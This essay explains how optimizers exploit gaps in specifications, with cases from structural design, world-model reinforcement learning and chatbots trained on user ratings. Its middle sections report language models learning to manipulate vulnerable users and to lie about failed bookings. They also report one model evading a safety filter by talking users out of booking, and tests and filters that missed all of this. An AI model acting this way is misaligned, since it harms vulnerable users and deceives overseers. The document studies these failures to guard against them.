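In topology optimization, a program takes a region, the loads on it and a fixed amount of material, and places the material to make the structure as stiff as possible. Engineers divide the region into small squares called finite elements and give each one a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998) surveys what can go wrong. The "optimal" layout often contains large areas where solid and empty squares alternate like a checkerboard.

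Solid squares that touch only at their corners can pass almost no force to one another, so a real checkerboard structure would be extremely weak. Díaz and Sigmund (1995), in *Checkerboard patterns in layout optimization*, compared the simulated stiffness of checkerboards with that of evenly spread material and concluded that the checkerboard's stiffness was an artefact of the simulation. Some engineers had previously believed that checkerboards were a kind of optimal microstructure.

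The error comes from the simplest kind of element, which tracks movement only at its four corners and interpolates in between. Two solid squares that meet at a corner share that point, so the simulation treats them as firmly joined. We can work out what this does to the score by stretching a whole checkerboard sheet evenly:

1. Each solid square pulls on its four corners.
2. At every corner, two solid squares meet diagonally, and their pulls are equal and opposite.
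3. All the corners are therefore in balance, and the simulation accepts even stretching as the correct solution.
4. The solid squares cover half the area and each stores as much energy as it would in a solid sheet, so the simulated stiffness is exactly half that of the solid sheet.

No real arrangement of half the material could be stiffer than this.

The optimizer finds the checkerboard because of how programs treat intermediate densities. Manufacturers usually want each point to be either solid or empty, so a common method gives a square of density $\rho$ only $\rho^p$ times the stiffness of solid material. With $p = 3$, spreading half the material evenly gives $0.5^3$, or 12.5%, of the full stiffness. A checkerboard with the same amount of material gets 50%, so it scores four times as well where the best design would have a density of one half. With no penalty ($p = 1$), the two would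 tie. The penalty is meant to make designs easier to manufacture, but it also strongly favors a pattern that nobody should build.

Elements with eight or nine points describe the deformation better and mostly prevent checkerboards, but they take much more computing time. In one of Díaz and Sigmund's examples, they prevented checkerboards only when $p$ was below 2.29. At that power, evenly spread half-density material has about 20% of the full stiffness, which suggests that a checkerboard's calculated stiffness was still roughly a fifth of the full value with these elements.

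Dividing the region into smaller squares does not help by itself, since the program then has more squares to arrange. Sigmund and Petersson show a beam whose layout became much more detailed, and different in kind, when the number of squares rose from 600 to 5,400. Part of this change is real, because more and smaller holes generally make a structure stiffer for the same amount of material. But if engineers also limit how finely the design may vary, they can make the checkerboards as faint as they want by using smaller squares. The simulation therefore has to be fine compared with the design, much as the number of conditions Drela sampled had to increase with the number of his variables.

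The most popular limit is a filter. The program normally decides where to add material by computing each element's sensitivity $s_i$, which is how much the score would change if element $i$ became slightly denser. The filter replaces the sensitivity of element $k$ with a weighted average over its neighbours,

$$\hat{s}_k = \frac{1}{\rho_k \sum_i H_i} \sum_i H_i\, \rho_i\, s_i,$$

where the weight $H_i$ falls steadily to zero at a chosen distance from $k$. An almost empty square in a checkerboard has solid neighbours, so its filtered sensitivity is large and the program adds material there. A solid square with empty neighbours has its sensitivity diluted. The pattern evens out.

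Sigmund and Petersson found the filter efficient and easy to use but regretted that it was a heuristic, with no proof that the filtered problem had a solution. Bourdin (2001), in *Filters in topology optimization*, proved that a solution exists for a version that filters the densities themselves, and showed that solutions converge as the mesh is refined. Filters are now standard in commercial software. SIMULIA's *Settings of the Mesh Filter*, part of the manual for the program Tosca Structure, describes a built-in filter and warns that a checkerboard is not a valid design.

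Another remedy limits the total length of the edges in the structure, but very thin bars can still form in some places because the limit applies only to the total. Limits on how quickly the density changes from each square to the next generally remove thin bars, but they require up to two extra constraints per square, which Sigmund and Petersson considered too slow for practical use. The filter has a similar local effect without extra constraints. Sigmund and Petersson advised against smoothing the final picture with image processing, as many commercial programs did automatically, because this hides the checkerboard without correcting the stiffness error that led to it.

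### Policies trained inside a learned model

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn reward. Researchers often train its policy inside a world model to save time on real equipment, and increasingly that model is a neural network trained on recordings of the real system. Such a network is inaccurate in places, and *model exploitation* occurs when a policy earns a high predicted reward because of those inaccuracies. In the terms used earlier, this is a case of a wrong world model, so comparing predictions with reality would reveal it.

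Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, proved a limit on the damage. Let $\epsilon_m$ measure the model's error on the data it learned from, and let $\epsilon_\pi$ measure how far the new policy has moved from the policy that collected the data. Rewards are at most $r_{\max}$ per step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Then the real return is at least the predicted return minus

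$$\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{\max}\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, no policy can earn more than 100. A model error of 0.01 allows a shortfall of 198, so the theory guarantees nothing at that error. A policy shift of 0.01 adds another 400 to the allowed shortfall, so the theory depends heavily on staying close to the data.

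Janner and colleagues found that real models did better than this worst case, and that models trained on more data coped better with new policies. They still used their model cautiously, running it for only a few steps at a time from states that had really occurred and switching among an ensemble of networks to make the predictions. They report that this combination was enough to prevent exploitation. In 2020, several groups developed more pessimistic methods for learning from a fixed set of recordings. One of these, MOReL, changes the model so that any move into a poorly known part of the environment leads to a state the policy can't leave.

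*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that such caution can reduce exploitation but seldom rule it out. The paper calls a model exploitable if the model and reality rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Its main theorem is that, if policies can vary continuously, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. The proof uses a geometric argument. Either every small change of policy that helps in the model also helps in reality, in which case the two rankings agree everywhere, or some small change helps in one and hurts in the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not avoid the problem.

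The theorem does not say how large the wrong rankings are, and a tiny one would hardly matter. A further result limits their size. Suppose the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most $\delta$, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter. The model and reality can't both prefer opposite policies by more than

$$\frac{\delta H(H-1)}{1 + \delta(H-1)}.$$

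(This is a rearrangement of the paper's formula.) With $\delta = 0.01$, the limit depends heavily on the horizon:

| Steps that matter ($H$) | Largest possible reward | Largest possible wrong ranking | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.8 | 8% |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 909 | 91% |

Some models reach the limit. A model that is 99% accurate at each step may therefore predict ten steps well but be nearly useless for a thousand.

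### Recent experiments with robots and games

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a humanoid robot to lift a box by its handle. Training took place entirely inside a network that had learned from 16.5 hours of recordings to predict what the robot's camera would record. The policy sometimes exploited this simulation. In one run, the simulated robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and pulled the box towards itself with what they call an "invisible force".

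They repaired the model by running the exploiting policies on the real robot, recording what happened and training the model on the new data. This took seven rounds and 4.4 hours of additional recordings. The final policy lifted the real box in eight of ten attempts, compared with seven for a policy that imitated human demonstrations.

Policies trained only in a smaller, less accurate model failed in all ten attempts on each of three different robots, while those trained in the large model succeeded eight or nine times. The smaller model was also badly overconfident. On the box task, the spread among its repeated predictions of the same sequence was only about 28% of its prediction error, compared with 67% for the large model. The pessimistic methods of 2020 penalize uncertainty, so they can't protect a policy where the model is confidently wrong.

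The training algorithm mattered as well as the accuracy of the model. With a different algorithm, policies from the same large models succeeded in only one to four of ten attempts. On a task where a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a goal, that algorithm at first produced a policy that repeatedly approached the cube and backed away, collecting a small reward each time.

Few experiments report a numerical gap between predicted and true performance. *DreamTrue* (2026) measures this gap for robot policies that handle objects with two arms. The researchers ran the actions of four policies through learned models and had people judge whether each predicted video ended in success. With a conventional learned model, the predicted success rate differed from the true rate by an average of 12.9 percentage points across 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty. The model mostly overestimated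 success, especially for poor policies, because it often showed failed grasps as completed ones. A line fitted to the results gives a predicted success rate of about 9% for a policy that never succeeds. Training the model to follow the robot's actions more faithfully cut the average error to 7.1 points and removed nearly all the bias.

In that test, a detailed physics simulation served as the ground truth, and nobody had optimized the policies against the learned models. The figures therefore measure how much error a policy could exploit. A policy trained inside a learned model could do worse, because training would favour behaviour that fails in the detailed simulation but succeeds in the model.

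*HaWMPO* (2026) trained policies in this way, using a fixed world model, and tested them in a separate simulation. The original policy succeeded in 48.7% of attempts. Ordinary training inside the world model raised this to 56.8%, and a method that accounts for events the model invents raised it to 63.7%. The invented events therefore seem to have reduced the gain from ordinary training by several percentage points.

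*Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual rewards over 30 test episodes of a standard task in which a two-link arm has to swing upright. The paper attributes this to the planner looking only a short way ahead and replanning at every step, which gives errors little time to build up. The result fits the table above, though it comes from only one task.

Long training runs inside a world model need another defence. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) trains a policy for a video game with ten heroes in simulated episodes of 1,400 time steps. The researchers conclude that a world model is wrong "where the policy goes", and they keep retraining it on the policy's newest real games. They also keep the policy close to the best version so far, and replace that version only when a new version wins real games. The robot researchers' seven rounds of repair worked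 on the same principle.

Of these experiments, the closest to a safety specification is in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), where several agents learn together under a limit on a safety cost. The agents see only the cost that the world model predicts, but the limit applies to the real cost. The paper proves that the difference between the two is exactly the sum, over the predicted steps, of the model's errors about the current cost and about what happens next. Given a bound on the average errors, keeping the predicted cost below the limit by the corresponding margin keeps the real cost within the limit. But the average is over the states that the real system visits under a given policy, so a margin measured on an earlier policy may be too small after further optimization.

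More optimization can also widen the gap by itself. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) cites earlier work on learned reward models, where the difference between the learned score and the true reward grows as the optimization budget increases.

### How much carries over to safety specifications

Like the insurers who only looked for the highest yield, Drela's aerofoil program exploited a gap without any information about it. The program did little damage when it controlled a few design variables but a lot when it controlled 40. A specification that worked well while people made a handful of decisions may therefore fail when software adjusts thousands of valves, even if the specification, the objective and the water stay the same.

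Engineers repaired most of these failures, usually by adding sampled conditions, filtering the design or retraining the model on real data. They could do so because the errors were easy to find. Drela computed the drag at the missing conditions with the program he already had, a checkerboard is obvious in a drawing, and operators can see a robot grasp at empty air. For the humanoid, a failed attempt also supplied the data for the repair.

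The designs in these examples lost performance, which the designers wanted and were bound to check eventually. A hidden harm may give no such signal. If a planner's model has no variable for lead, its operators can't vary the missing conditions in simulation, and trying the plan in reality exposes people to lead. A utility doesn't have the same reason to check for a harm that doesn't affect its output or costs.

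## Language models that harm a small group of users

A company that runs a chatbot can be in the same position as that utility. It sees how users rate replies, but a user tempted to start gambling again may well give a good rating to a reply that encourages them to, and the harm comes later, outside the conversation. If the company trains the chatbot to earn good ratings and only a few users reward bad advice, its averages may look fine while those users get harmful replies.

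Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this possibility on simulated users. Companies have good reasons to train on user ratings, since the data are free, satisfied users come back more often, and a model can learn to suit each person. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests.

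### Training on simulated ratings

The experiment had four settings. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote 128,000 opening conversations for them.

| Setting | Openings | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 76,800 | A user with a problem such as gambling, smoking or anger talks to a therapy chatbot | Encourage the behaviour |
| Booking | 12,800 | The chatbot tries to book a flight or a table, and the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Claim that the booking worked |
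| Advice | 25,600 | A user wonders whether to do something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | 12,800 | A user asks a question that reveals their political views | Agree, however extreme the view |

Training then ran in rounds:

1. The current model replies to thousands of simulated users, each with a new opening.
2. A second language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
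3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth count as thumbs-down.
4. The researchers train the model on these examples with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. Many other methods need someone to compare two replies to the same message, and thumbs-up data don't include such comparisons.
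5. The next round begins with the updated model.

The researchers stopped when the ratings no longer rose and kept the version with the highest ratings, as a company probably would.

In the first set of runs, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded harmful replies. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. This surprised the researchers, because KTO can only reinforce replies that the model produces, and a model with safety training seldom produces very harmful ones. Slight differences between acceptable replies were apparently enough to start the process. The same thing happened with three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

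### When only 2% of users reward harmful replies

Many people who talk to a therapy chatbot would rate an honest answer higher than one that endorses a bad habit. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into *gameable* users, from whom a chatbot can get positive feedback by harmful means, and everyone else.

The groups differed in how users were described and how replies were rated. Each opening included notes about the user, like the memory that some chatbots keep. These portrayed gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. For gameable users, the rating model had instructions to favour replies that affirmed the harmful choice, such as a decision to overspend. The other users rewarded replies that were compassionate but set boundaries, as Carroll explains in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the work.

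When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model still learned to give them harmful replies, and it treated the other 98% much as it had before training. The web summary of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* reports that the amount of harm to gameable users hardly changed when their share of the population did.

One comparison uses two versions of a user who had shouted at a colleague in the kitchen where he works and then snapped at his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised him for recognizing the damage and offered to look for the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family and advised him to assert his dominance.

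A hypothetical set of ratings explains why a small group is enough:

| | Gameable user | Other user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply | 9 | 2 |
| Careful reply | 5 | 8 |

If 2% of users are gameable, careful replies to everyone earn an average of 7.94 points. Harmful replies to everyone earn 2.14, so a model that had to treat all users alike would stay careful. But harmful replies to the gameable users alone earn 8.02. The gain of 0.08 points is small, but it stays positive however small the group is, because the model loses nothing with the other users. An optimizer that takes small gains will therefore target the gameable users.

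Training still needs enough examples, and the web summary argues that the number of gameable conversations matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris from the small part of its training text that mentions the city. In a round with 4,000 conversations, 2% is 80 conversations. A company with hundreds of millions of users could collect far more examples from a far smaller share of them.

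### How well the model must know its users

Targeting only works if the model can tell the groups apart. In the experiment this was easy, because the notes gave the answer away. The researchers also ran follow-up tests with less obvious cues, in which half of the users were gameable:

| Difference between the groups | Result |
|---|---|
| Gameable users like red and the others like blue | The model learned to target faster than it did from notes about gullibility |
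| Clear difference in the opening message, no notes | Also faster |
| Subtle difference in the opening message, no notes | The model struggled after one message but not after a second exchange |
| No difference in the opening | Harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others |

The results with favourite colours suggest that the model did not need a cue obviously connected to vulnerability. The researchers think the word "gullible" may even have slowed the learning, because the model's safety training could have made it more careful with users described that way.

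However, these tests used an even split, which makes targeting easier. With the ratings in my example table above, a harmful reply raises the expected rating only if the chance that the user is gameable exceeds 60%. When half of all users are gameable, a cue is enough if it is more than 1.5 times as common among them as among other users. When only 2% are, it must be more than 73 times as common, or the model will lose more in ratings from the users it misjudges than it gains from the rest. The majority's ratings therefore protect a small group that the model can't identify with confidence. The notes in the 2% experiment were clear enough to remove this protection. Long conversations might reveal as much about real users, and the researchers meant the notes partly as a stand-in for such conversations, but they didn't test this with only 2% of users gameable.

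The conference version, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), therefore makes a more careful claim. The 2024 version predicts that a model *will* learn in training to target a group that makes up 2% of users, while the 2025 version states that it *can*, depending partly on how easy those users are to identify.

### Why ordinary tests missed the harm

The researchers ran one public test of toxic language and two of sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or honesty. The first sycophancy test measures how much a model's quiz answers change when the user suggests an answer. The second measures how much its feedback on a poem or an argument changes when the user says they like it or wrote it. Lower scores are better.

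| Model | Quiz answers | Feedback on work | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the model before training, or slightly better. The test questions did not include notes about a gullible user, so they never triggered the behaviour. In the comments on the web summary, one of the researchers guessed that adding such notes to the questions would raise the scores a lot.

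An average over realistic therapy conversations would reflect only a little of the harm. Even if every reply to a gameable user were harmful, only 2% of all therapy replies would be. If therapy made up 1% of the chatbot's conversations, the overall share would be 0.02%. An automated judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would then flag about 1.02% of all replies instead of 1.00%, and nobody would notice the difference.

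The judge may also need to know who the user is. The researchers measured harm with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For milder problems such as overeating, the model counted encouragement as harmful only when its input showed that the user was gullible. Harm in these cases depends on both the reply and the user, so an auditor who reads only the replies lacks part of the fine state.

Reading the model's reasoning did not help much either. The researchers asked a model from a training run with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, although the training had not involved written reasoning. When they asked the same model whether recommending drug use is ever excusable, it said no.

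### Attempts to prevent it

The researchers first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful replies, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the test scores, as the last row of the table shows, so a company relying on those tests would have become more confident in a model that was still harmful.

They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out problematic conversations before each round of training. They tried several versions of the filter, including one with a stricter threshold and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of bad replies. These often reduced the harm, but none worked reliably in all four settings.

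In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned the behaviour from the milder ones that got through. The filter also failed as training continued, when it ended up rejecting nearly all of the therapy conversations. The web summary suggests that if slightly worse replies consistently earn higher ratings than slightly better ones, the model extrapolates to replies worse than any in its training data.

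In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings. The model then learned to talk users out of booking, which also let it avoid admitting that the tool had failed. For example, it told someone who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring. The filter had access to the failed tool calls and instructions to treat hidden errors as deception, but it rarely rejected these replies.

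### Whether this is relocation of harm

The natural baseline is the model before training. The experiment had no explicit safety bound, so suppose the company allows at most 5% of therapy replies to be harmful. The original model meets this limit because almost none of its replies are harmful. The trained model also meets it, even if all its replies to gameable users are harmful, because those users receive only 2% of the replies. The trained model earns higher ratings and does more hidden harm than the original, so the additional harm counts as relocation.

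A 1% limit on the overall share of harmful replies would reject this model but pass one that targeted 0.5% of users. To guarantee that at most a tenth of the replies to a group of 2% of users are harmful, the overall limit would have to be 0.2%, by the group bound from Markov's inequality.

However, training added harm to the gameable users that the hypothetical limit allowed; it did not move harm to them from the other 98% of users. A company that allowed no increase in harm over the original model and measured harm accurately on representative users would have caught the added harm.

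The booking results with the filter are closer to the definition. The filter served as the specification, the ratings ranked whatever it accepted, and the deception changed from a form the filter detected to one it usually missed. Users were worse off than with the original model, which admitted that the tool had failed. The match is still imperfect, because the filter applied to the training data and did not block replies from the finished model.

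The experiment's setup also assumes much of the five-premise argument for expecting hidden harm. The researchers instructed the simulated gameable users to reward harmful replies, so avoiding harm was certain to lower ratings. The ratings included no penalty for harm. The experiment therefore tests whether the search finds the harmful replies and confines them to the users who reward them, even when the model starts with safety training. The search does both quickly, with a simple training method.

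It is unclear how often this would happen with real people. Williams and colleagues did not test this, because repeatedly deploying such models would be expensive and ethically doubtful. Some details of their experiments are also unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. The conversations had only one or two exchanges, and training on longer ones, with up to ten, was too unstable to produce much more harm. The researchers argue that better training methods would make the manipulation more effective. That is plausible, but a more capable model might also keep its safety training better.

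Williams and colleagues point to two pieces of evidence from outside their simulations. In a study with human participants, Wen and colleagues found that training on people's feedback can make a model better at convincing them that its wrong answers are right. A model normally knows nothing about evaluators like those in that study, but it can learn about each of its users, so Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier to manipulate. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do very harmful things occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. Those cases are suggestive, but there are few of them and other causes could explain them.

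### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that had been trained partly on user ratings. The company finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

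The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes that user ratings probably increased the sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

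Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations showed no general problem, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the positive test results over the expert testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

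Such a trial measures whether users like the model on average, so it can easily miss a harm that affects few users or that users enjoy at first. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. An update that harmed one user in a thousand would harm 500,000 people, but a trial with 10,000 users would include only about ten of them, and some of those might rate the model highly.

The previous version of GPT-4o is a fair baseline, since it had also passed OpenAI's review. The update did worse than that version on something the review did not track, so it looks like a case of omitted harm. The evidence that the harm fell on a small group is much weaker. OpenAI did not publish a breakdown by type of user, and its description suggests that the model flattered people in general. A *New York Times* article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's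 *Tech Brief* on the episode, but individual stories can't show how many people an update harmed, or whether the previous version would have treated them better.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good. Such tests would probably have caught the April update, because its flattery was widespread. They may not catch a model that behaves badly only with certain users, because Williams and colleagues trained a model with 2% gameable users and it passed two sycophancy tests as easily as the original model did.

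## Ways to stop harm from moving where the specification does not look

OpenAI's sycophancy tests and EPA's separate averages for each monitoring location are both remedies in which people found the detail that had hidden the harm and started to track it.

### Adding detail where a plan exploits its absence

In 2000, Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, an automated version of this remedy for checking hardware and software. It starts from a sound abstraction, a coarse model that includes everything the detailed system can do.

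1. A program searches the coarse model for a way to violate the specification.
2. If there is none, the detailed system is safe too, and the procedure stops.
3. If there is one, the program replays it on the detailed system. If the violation also occurs there, it is a real fault.
4. If it can't occur there, the coarse model has merged situations that it should have kept apart. The program splits them and starts again.

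The model stays coarse except where detail turns out to matter. But this procedure corrects false alarms, so it misses hidden harm in plans that pass. To catch that harm, engineers also have to work out the fine state that the chosen plan leads to, and add a variable if they find harm there. This takes far less work than checking the whole detailed system. In the water example, they would calculate 100 concentrations for one plan instead of considering $10^{178}$ combinations.

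Suppose the utility replays the cheapest plan and finds the 16 districts with untreated water. It caps every district at 50 units, because water becomes harmful at 50, and keeps the limit of 10 on the mean. The planner now leaves exactly 50 units in each of the 20 districts where treatment costs most and none in the others. The number of people with harmful water rises from 160,000 to 200,000.

| Cap per district | Cheapest plan | Cost | People harmed | People harmed if harm really starts at 45 |
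|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 districts at 60, one at 40 | 5,205.8 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 50 | 20 at 50 | 5,207.5 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 49 | 20 at 49, one at 20 | 5,207.7 | 0 | 200,000 |
| 20 | 50 at 20 | 5,222.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | all at 10 | 5,247.5 | 0 | 0 |

The planner puts as many districts as it can right at the cap, so a small mistake in the cap affects all of them at once. The cap therefore needs a margin. Here, lowering it from 49 to 20 raises the cost by less than 0.3%.

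A district's concentration may be an average. If the utility can treat neighbourhoods separately, a district with a mean of 20 could have a third of its residents on untreated water. Fifty such districts would have about 167,000 people on untreated water, slightly more than under the original plan.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives one answer to when to stop refining a specification. If the planner's score for every feasible plan is within $\varepsilon$ of the score that people would give it, then the planner's top choice is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse, on people's own score, than the plan they would have chosen. In the worst case, the planner scores its own choice $\varepsilon$ too high and the better plan $\varepsilon$ too low. The condition has to hold for every feasible plan, and the paper warns that an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the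 plans that optimization reaches.

### Does the patching end?

Forbidding a harmful plan can fail in a way that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls the *nearest unblocked strategy*. The optimizer moves to whichever remaining plan scores best, and that is often a close variant that is just as harmful. For example, an AI system tasked with making people happy might plan to give them heroin. If its designers ban heroin, it may choose another opioid.

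Patching ends when the best remaining plan is harmless. Each patch removes at least one harmful plan, so the number of patches can't exceed the number of harmful plans that score above the best harmless one. That number may be small or extremely large.

It is manageable in the water example. Suppose the utility adds a cap of 49 units only in districts where it has already found harmful water.

| Round | Districts with a cap | Districts with harmful water | People harmed |
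|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16 | 160,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 3 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 19 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Three patches are enough, and 80 districts never need a cap, because the limit on the mean lets the planner leave only 1,000 units in the water. Each capped district uses up 49 of them, so after 20 capped districts too few units remain to make another district's water harmful.

Limiting the total harm that a specification tracks does not limit the harm it omits. A factory that can design new chemicals might have 1,000 toxic ones that are cheaper to use than the best harmless one, and banning them one at a time would take 1,000 rounds of patching the specification. A rule that treats every untested chemical as if it were the most toxic one known would rule them all out at once, but it would also block harmless chemicals until somebody tested them. In general, broader patches take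 fewer rounds but rule out more good plans.

The evidence from real optimizers is mixed. Drela's aerofoil program produced a new set of bumps for each added flight condition, but the losses between the conditions shrank each time. The booking chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained behaved more like Yudkowsky's example. Their filter stopped it from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking.

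A round of patching costs only computation if a detailed model reveals the harm, and far more if people have to suffer it first.

### Limits for many groups at once

A specification can also set a limit for each group of people before any harm appears. But everyone belongs to many groups, and a plan can meet the limit for each group while concentrating harm where groups overlap. Suppose half of a region's people live in the north and half in the south, and half of each live in old buildings. A plan gives harmful water to 20% of the people in old buildings in the north, 20% of those in new buildings in the south, and nobody else. Then 10% of the people in the north, in the south, in old buildings and in new buildings have harmful water, so the plan would pass a 10% limit on each of these four groups.

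In their 2018 work on classifiers, Michael Kearns, Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Steven Wu named this problem *fairness gerrymandering*. They proposed protecting every group that a simple rule can pick out from people's recorded characteristics. With 20 yes-or-no characteristics, a rule can require a yes, require a no or ignore each one, so there are $3^{20}$ possible groups, or about 3.5 billion.

Surprisingly, the number of groups adds little to the data required. Let each person's harm lie between 0 and 1, and sample $m$ members of a group. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the chance that the sample average is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. For $G$ groups, the chance that any of the averages is off by that much is at most $G$ times as large. To keep it below $\delta$, it is enough to have

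$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2G/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

sampled members in every group. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$:

| Groups | Members needed in each | People to sample if the smallest group is 10% of the region | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 740 | 7,400 | 74,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 | 21,200 | 212,000 |
| 3.5 billion | 5,130 | 51,300 | 513,000 |

Increasing the number of groups from one to 3.5 billion multiplies the required sample by seven, and shrinking the smallest group from 10% to 1% multiplies it by ten. In the last case, the utility would have to sample more than half of the region's million residents. Kearns and colleagues avoid this by letting the permitted gap grow as the group shrinks. If the gap times the group's share may not exceed 0.01, a group of 10% can be worse off than the average by 0.1, but a group of 1% can be worse off by 1, so the limit does not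 protect it. A limit on the overall average has the same weakness, as Markov's inequality shows.

Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated group can be as hard as a learning problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient solution, even for simple kinds of groups. In practice, they search with ordinary learning algorithms, which may miss the worst-treated group.

Also in 2018, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues applied the idea to predictions. A predictor is *multicalibrated* if its risk estimates are right within every group of a large collection. If it gives some members of a group a 30% risk, about 30% of them suffer the harm. The researchers' method looks for a group in which the predictions are wrong, corrects them and repeats.

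This kind of patching provably ends. In the simplest version, which compares only each group's average prediction with its average harm, correcting an error of $\alpha$ in a group with share $w$ lowers the mean squared error by at least $w\alpha^2$. The mean squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below zero, so at most $1/(w\alpha^2)$ corrections are possible, or 40,000 when $w = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. Forbidding one plan after another has no such guarantee, because each patch may remove only one plan out of billions.

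In 2024, Dutch Hansen and colleagues tried multicalibration on tables, images and text, and found that models with good calibration overall tended to be close to multicalibrated already, so there was often little to correct. But their tests did not include a planner choosing whom to put at risk. A planner that changes how the utility treats its water may also change the link between people's characteristics and their risk, and then the old predictions no longer hold.

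Harm can still move to groups outside the collection. A planner can single out only people it can recognize from its own information, so it makes sense to define the groups from that information. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, a limit for users whose notes described them as gullible would have caught the harmful replies. But a large language model can recognize people by their writing style and by other patterns far more complicated than a combination of 20 characteristics.

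### Choosing at random from the better plans

Refinement and group limits work only against harms that somebody has thought to measure, but limiting the search can also reduce harms that nobody has thought of. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, proposed a way to do this called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces. It needs a *baseline distribution* over plans, such as the probability that a human planner would choose each one. The quantilizer ranks the plans by task value, keeps the top share $q$, and picks one of those at random according to their baseline probabilities.

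Write $D(p)$ for the baseline probability of plan $p$ and $Q(p)$ for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Plans below the cut get probability zero. The plans above it had a total probability of $q$ and now have a total of 1, so each one becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before. Either way, $Q(p) \le D(p)/q$. Hidden harm is never negative, so

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[H] = \sum_p Q(p)H(p) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_p D(p)H(p) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[H]}{q}.$$

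For example, if the baseline has a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster and $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in ten thousand. The bound holds regardless of how harm is related to task value or how heavy harm's tail is.

Picking the best of $n$ plans has a matching bound. A plan can be picked only if it is among the $n$ draws, and the chance of that is at most $nD(p)$, so expected hidden harm grows by at most a factor of $n$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the distance between the best-of-$n$ choice and the baseline using Rényi divergences, a family of measures. The infinite-order divergence is the log of the largest factor by which any plan's probability increases. Its bound is $\log n$, so that factor is also at most $n$.

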